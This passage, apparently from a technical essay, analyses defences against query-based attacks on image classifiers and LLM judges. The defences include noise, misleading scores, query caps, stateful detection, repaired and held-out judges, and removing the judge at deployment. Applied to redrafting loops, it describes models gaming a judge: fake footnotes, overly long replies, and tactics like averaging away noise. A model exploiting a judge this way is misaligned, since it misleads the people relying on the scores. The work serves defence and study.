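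If the noise is new for each query, an attacker can submit the same picture $n$ times and average the scores, which reduces the noise to $1/\sqrt{n}$ of that in a single score. With a fixed budget of 10,000 queries, ten repeats per picture cut Square Attack's failure rate on CIFAR-10 from 30% to 12%. But a gradient-estimation attack on ImageNet did slightly worse with averaging, because the repeats used up queries and left it fewer steps. When Qin and colleagues tuned the step size and the number of repeats in the attacker's favour, Square Attack fooled the 93.6% classifier on 88% of pictures, compared with 98% without the noise.

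*Random Logit Scaling*, the method of Dashtbani and colleagues, avoids the loss of accuracy. Logits are the raw numbers from which a classifier computes its probabilities. The defence multiplies all of them by one random positive number $m$, drawn afresh for each query. If two labels have probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$, the reported probabilities satisfy

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^m$$

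A ratio above 1 stays above 1, so the top label never changes. In the earlier example, "dog" had a probability of 0.70 and "wolf" 0.20, a ratio of 3.5. The attacker would see a ratio of 1.9 if $m$ is 0.5, 12 if $m$ is 2, and about 276,000 if $m$ is 10. They couldn't tell whether a change in the ratio came from the picture or from $m$.

With $m$ drawn from between 0.5 and 1,000, Square Attack's success rate fell from 100% to 43% on a CIFAR-10 classifier and to 49% on an ImageNet one. But a range this wide nearly hides the scores. In the dog example, more than 99% of answers would show a ratio above 150, so the attacker would learn little more than the label. Users who need to know how confident the classifier is lose that information too.

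Averaging weakens this defence as well. Depending on the range of $m$, Square Attack succeeded on 36% to 40% of pictures with single queries, 43% to 55% with ten repeats, and 72% to 74% with 100. The test with 100 repeats used a different sample, so the comparison is approximate. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can observe the same input often enough could remove the effect of the randomness.

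### Scores that mislead consistently

An attacker can't average away a distortion that is the same every time. A 2022 defence called "Adversarial Attack on Attackers" (AAA) reverses the reported margin within short intervals, so real progress looks like a setback. An attacker who works this out can follow the apparent setbacks instead. Fu and colleagues tested an attack that changes direction whenever it stops making progress. It cut a defended classifier's accuracy to 22%, compared with 73% under the ordinary attack. With a wavy version of AAA, designed to prevent this, accuracy fell from 52% to 37%.

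Their own method, *Dashed Line Defense*, tries to mislead the attacker in both directions. It divides the margin into intervals of length $\tau$, and each interval into narrow strips. If the true margin $L$ lies in an interval that starts at $b$, the attacker sees

$$L_{\text{reported}} = \begin{cases} b + h\tau + (1-h)(L-b) & \text{in alternate strips} \\ b + h\tau - h(L-b) & \text{in the remaining strips} \end{cases}$$

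where $h$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Take $\tau = 10$ and $h = 0.3$, and suppose the attacker's best picture has a true margin of 14, which the second formula reports as 11.8. The attacker then finds a better picture with a true margin of 13. The defence reports it as 15.1 or 12.1, depending on the strip, and since both are above 11.8, the attacker rejects it. Only a jump to a margin below 10 would register as progress. An attacker who looks for higher numbers instead runs into the same problem with the two formulas' roles reversed.

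Fu and colleagues prove that if no step can change the margin by more than $\epsilon$, an ordinary attack succeeds with probability at most

$$p^{\left\lfloor \frac{\tau - \epsilon}{\epsilon} \right\rfloor}$$

even with unlimited queries, where $p$ is the chance that the first formula applies. With $\tau = 6$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $p = 0.5$, this is about 3%. The proof uses a random version of the defence and assumes that the clean picture's margin is at least $\tau$. These conditions evidently don't hold for many real pictures, because the ordinary Square Attack still fooled the defended classifier on 28% of them within 2,500 queries. Its larger squares may change the margin by too much, or some pictures may start too close to the boundary.

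The most effective of the four tactics Fu and colleagues tried sometimes accepts a worse score to escape traps. It reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 61%, while the ordinary attack reduced the undefended classifier's to 1.6%. They describe the 61% as an equilibrium between attacker and defender, but a fifth tactic might lower the accuracy further.

Javeri and colleagues' *Gradient Confusion Defense* goes further by calculating, for each query, probabilities that would point an attacker's gradient estimate away from the true gradient while keeping the top label the same. On CIFAR-10, with at most 1,000 queries, Square Attack's success fell from 88% to 4% when the overall size of the change to the image was limited, and from 99% to 31% when the change to each colour value was limited.

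They also tested two adaptive attacks on a Vision Transformer. The more successful one fooled the classifier on 30% of pictures, compared with 36% under Random Logit Scaling and 41% under AAA. In their main results, however, the unmodified Square Attack fooled the same defended network on 34% of pictures. If both tests set the same limits on changes to the pictures, the adaptations made the attack weaker, and 34% is the better estimate of the worst case. Averaging wastes nine queries in ten because the defence gives every repeat the same answer.

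It is less clear why the method works so well. Javeri and colleagues traced ten CIFAR-10 pictures and found that the direction exposed to the attacker differed from the true one by about 25 to 28 degrees on average. Their theorem for small random steps implies that this makes roughly 15% of the decisions to keep or reject a change wrong. That seems too few to explain such a large fall in success, and they concede that the traces don't establish the cause. The defence adds about 15% to the computing time. It also distorts the probabilities more than the alternatives do, by an average total of 0.58 out of a possible 2, compared with 0.11 to 0.33.

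All three of the 2026 methods leave the top label unchanged, so an attacker can still fall back on a slower, label-only attack.

### Distorted scores in a redrafting loop

These experiments all used image classifiers. Distorting a classifier's scores does little harm to ordinary users, who want only the label of a picture, and it hinders attackers, who need small differences between scores. But a model that is honestly redrafting a report also needs those small differences.

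Suppose the judge adds random noise with a standard deviation of one point to each score. A rewrite that gains half a point through a real improvement will then score lower than the previous draft 36% of the time, or 13% of the time if the loop averages ten scores for each draft. The same percentages apply to a rewrite that gains half a point from a footnote that supports nothing. The noise therefore slows the loop without favoring real improvements over false ones.

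Consistently misleading scores would be worse, because the loop would discard real improvements and could file the poorer of two drafts. Gradient confusion also has no direct equivalent for text, since it relies on how scores respond to tiny continuous changes in an image.

Distorting feedback makes more sense when an outsider is running the search. The rewriter that Gong and colleagues used against jailbreak searches misled the searcher's judge, and the target's owner lost nothing when the search failed. A company running its own loop wants the search to succeed. It can limit what the proposer learns about the judge without giving it false information, by returning only verdicts or by reporting only large improvements, as the Ladder does.

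### Query caps

A cap on queries limits the second premise, but the image experiments suggest that it has to be low to matter. When Dashtbani and colleagues raised the limit from 1,000 queries to 10,000, Square Attack's success rate rose only from 76% to 86% against the weaker of two levels of input noise, and from 45% to 46% against Random Logit Scaling with the widest range. Most of the successes came within the first 1,000 queries, so a cap at that level would have prevented few of them.

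Caps work better when combined with noise, because averaging out the noise uses up queries. An attacker who repeats each query 100 times under a cap of 1,000 can test only ten pictures.

In the earlier example of the redrafting loop, one rewrite in four fixes a real fault, one in twenty exploits an error in the judge, and a report needs six gains to get from 6 to 9. With a cap of 30 rewrites, a report with plenty of fixable faults still reaches 9 about 92% of the time, but a report with only two fixable faults needs four false gains and gets there only 6% of the time.

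But the same cap can stop a poor first draft from improving enough. A report that starts at 3 needs twelve gains, and even if it has plenty of fixable faults, it reaches 9 within 30 rewrites only 16% of the time. The company could send the unfinished reports to a person, but it would then pay for human work on drafts that the model could have fixed. The company also has to count queries per report, not per session.

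### Detecting runs of similar queries

*Stateful detection* stores past queries and compares each new one with them. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed it in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020). An attack on an image classifier sends many slightly altered copies of one picture, whereas ordinary users mostly send unrelated pictures, so the service can block an account that sends a run of near-duplicates. Like a cap, this limits how many queries an attacker can make, but it is meant to leave ordinary users unaffected.

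Qin and colleagues object that similar queries need not arrive close together, so the service may have to store a long history and compare every new query with it. Fu and colleagues add that detection pushes attackers to use fewer queries, even if each one takes more computing time to prepare.

The method is much less useful for a judge inside a loop, where honest revision also produces near-duplicates. The company's fourteen drafts are all reports on the same supplier, and many differ by only a sentence or two. Suppose one loop in 100 exploits the judge, and a detector flags 95% of those loops and 90% of the honest ones. About 99 flags in 100 would then be false alarms.

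Exact repeats are not clear evidence of an attack, because attackers and honest users both use them to average out noise. Al Masoud and colleagues list combining several runs among the ordinary ways to reduce randomness in an LLM judge's output. The judge's software could store the first score for each text and return it whenever that text is resubmitted, which would make exact repeats useless to an attacker. But this would also prevent honest users from averaging, and a first score that was high by chance would become permanent.

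A detector could still be useful if a flag led to a closer check instead of a ban. The number of rewrites since the last gain in score may be a better warning than similarity.

### Repairing the judge

Developers can address the first premise by repairing the judge. They collect outputs that the judge wrongly passed, label them as bad, and train the judge on them. If they can't retrain it, they can add the labelled examples to its instructions. The judge should then stop making those mistakes, and the proposer keeps full access to the judge's scores.

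The collection is limited to errors that somebody has already found. Suppose the one-in-twenty chance of a false gain comes from ten separate faults in the judge, all equally easy to exploit. A loop that needs four false gains finds them in about 80 rewrites. Repairing one fault raises that to about 89 rewrites, and repairing five raises it to about 160, because the proposer can still exploit the remaining faults.

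In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small language model to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. A separate copy of the original model judged its replies, rewarding those that matched the meaning and information in the person's actual reply. The trained model learned to exploit the judge in several ways, including by writing very long replies. Better filtering stopped some of the simpler tricks, but a reward based on length "introduced other hacks". Gandhi et al. give no figures for these fixes, so the evidence is only anecdotal.

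Image researchers have tested a more thorough repair called *adversarial training*, in which developers generate adversarial examples and add them to the training data with the correct labels. Qin and colleagues tested classifiers that other researchers had trained this way.

| Pictures | Defence | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Square Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 96.6% | 98% |
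| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 89.5% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training and noise | 87.4% | 27% |
| ImageNet | None | 74.9% | 100% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial training | 61.6% | 84% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial training and noise | 58.2% | 61% |

The training helped, but the attack still often succeeded, and the classifiers made more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Other differences in how they were trained may explain part of that increase. A repaired judge could also make more mistakes on ordinary reports. If it learns to penalize footnotes because many of the bad reports had them, it will mark down reports whose footnotes are sound.

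### A held-out judge

Adding a held-out judge leaves the first judge's errors and the proposer's feedback unchanged, but a bad report now has to pass both judges, and the search has had no feedback from the second.

Suppose the held-out judge passes 2% of the false positives that the loop finds against the first judge. One check then stops 98% of them. The company still has to decide what happens after a rejection. If the loop automatically starts again, the held-out judge's verdicts become part of the search. With 50 independent retries, each ending in a new false positive, the chance that at least one gets through is

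$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

The held-out judge has become a queried judge, even though the proposer has never seen its score and may not know that it exists.

Errors that the two judges share make this worse. A held-out judge might pass only 2% of ordinary bad reports but a much larger share of those that fooled the first judge, particularly if both are LLMs with similar training. Iyengar found this overlap among LLM judges of mathematics answers. The table shows the chance that at least one false positive gets through, assuming independent tries.

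| Share of the loop's false positives that the held-out judge passes | 1 try | 5 tries | 10 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 10% | 18% | 64% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 99% |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 97% | Almost 100% |

Real retries may not be independent. If each one slightly alters the rejected report, the held-out judge will probably keep rejecting them for the same reason, and fewer will get through than if they were independent, whereas more will get through if the proposer learns from the rejections.

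The table also assumes that the proposer can't write a good report for this task. If instead half the reports that pass the first judge are good, and the held-out judge passes 90% of the good ones and 2% of the false positives, the loop needs about two tries on average and 98% of the accepted reports are good. As in best-of-n sampling, retries are dangerous mainly on tasks where the proposer keeps failing. The company can allow one or two retries and then send the report to a person.

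The dialogue experiment offers a little evidence that a stronger model makes a useful held-out judge. Gandhi and colleagues report that all the tricks their model had learned were less effective against Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that was too expensive to use in training. They give no figures, so we can't tell whether Opus would have passed 2% of the bad replies or 30%.

Before training, the small judge looked like a reasonable substitute for Claude. Their scores on 100 samples correlated above 0.5 on both qualities the reward measured. Those samples were collected before training, so the check couldn't show how the two judges would differ on the replies that training later produced. A company choosing a held-out judge should test it on false positives from its own training loop.

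Using a held-out judge makes genuine improvement harder because the judge's comments can't go back to the proposer. If the judge flags a real mistake in the accounts, a person can use that to correct the report, but the loop can't. The separation can also weaken over time. Developers who read the rejections each month and adjust the proposer's instructions are slowly optimizing it against the held-out judge, and will eventually need a new judge.

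### Removing the judge at deployment

A developer can use the judge freely while building the system and then remove it. For example, a prompt optimiser tunes instructions on old contracts, and the developer freezes the highest-scoring version. In use, the model writes one answer for each new contract and receives no score. The second premise no longer holds for new contracts, so the system can't search for errors the judge would make on them.

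It still keeps any general habits it learned during tuning. For example, frozen instructions from Wahi's optimiser would continue to produce the judge's favoured terms after access to the judge was removed.

Gandhi and colleagues' results show how much damage such habits can do. They trained two versions of their model against the judge, one with and one without reasoning before each reply. The judge's rewards rose throughout training. Human annotators compared each model's replies with what the person in the conversation had said, without knowing which was which. The original model's replies won 36.5% of the time, but those of the judge-trained versions never won. The judge played no part in these comparisons, so removing it after training had not undone the harm. The study used only two annotators and 100 conversations per model, but a drop from 36.5% to zero is too large to be chance.

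They also trained models without a judge, by making the real human replies more probable. These models won 47% of comparisons without reasoning and 50% with it; a rate of 50% would mean that annotators couldn't tell the replies from real ones. Replacing the judge with examples of good work avoids the problem, but only where enough examples exist. A company with a large archive of accountant-approved reports could train a model this way.

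Freezing also makes the remaining errors easier to measure. Suppose an accountant checks 200 reports from a frozen system and finds 10 that are bad but that the judge would have passed. The company can then expect about 5% of similar reports to have this problem, plus or minus about three percentage points. In a live loop, the rate would depend on how many rewrites each report needed, and it could rise when the company raised the query budget.

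Without access to the judge, the system can no longer correct its work on each new input, which can be a large loss. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) reports gains of up to 17 points from giving a model verifiers to use as tools. That is a best case, and its value depends on how many extra false positives come with it. If a wrong output does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, 17 more correct outputs per 100 tasks are worth having only if there are no more than four extra wrong ones.

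The company can restrict access to some checks and not others. A program that confirms that the figures in the supplier report add up can answer unlimited queries, because the easiest way to satisfy it is usually to correct the sums. The program must also check the figures against the supplier's books, or the proposer could pass by changing a figure to fit the total. An LLM that rates how thorough the report seems is much easier to satisfy without improving the report, so the company has more reason to withhold the LLM's scores from the proposer.
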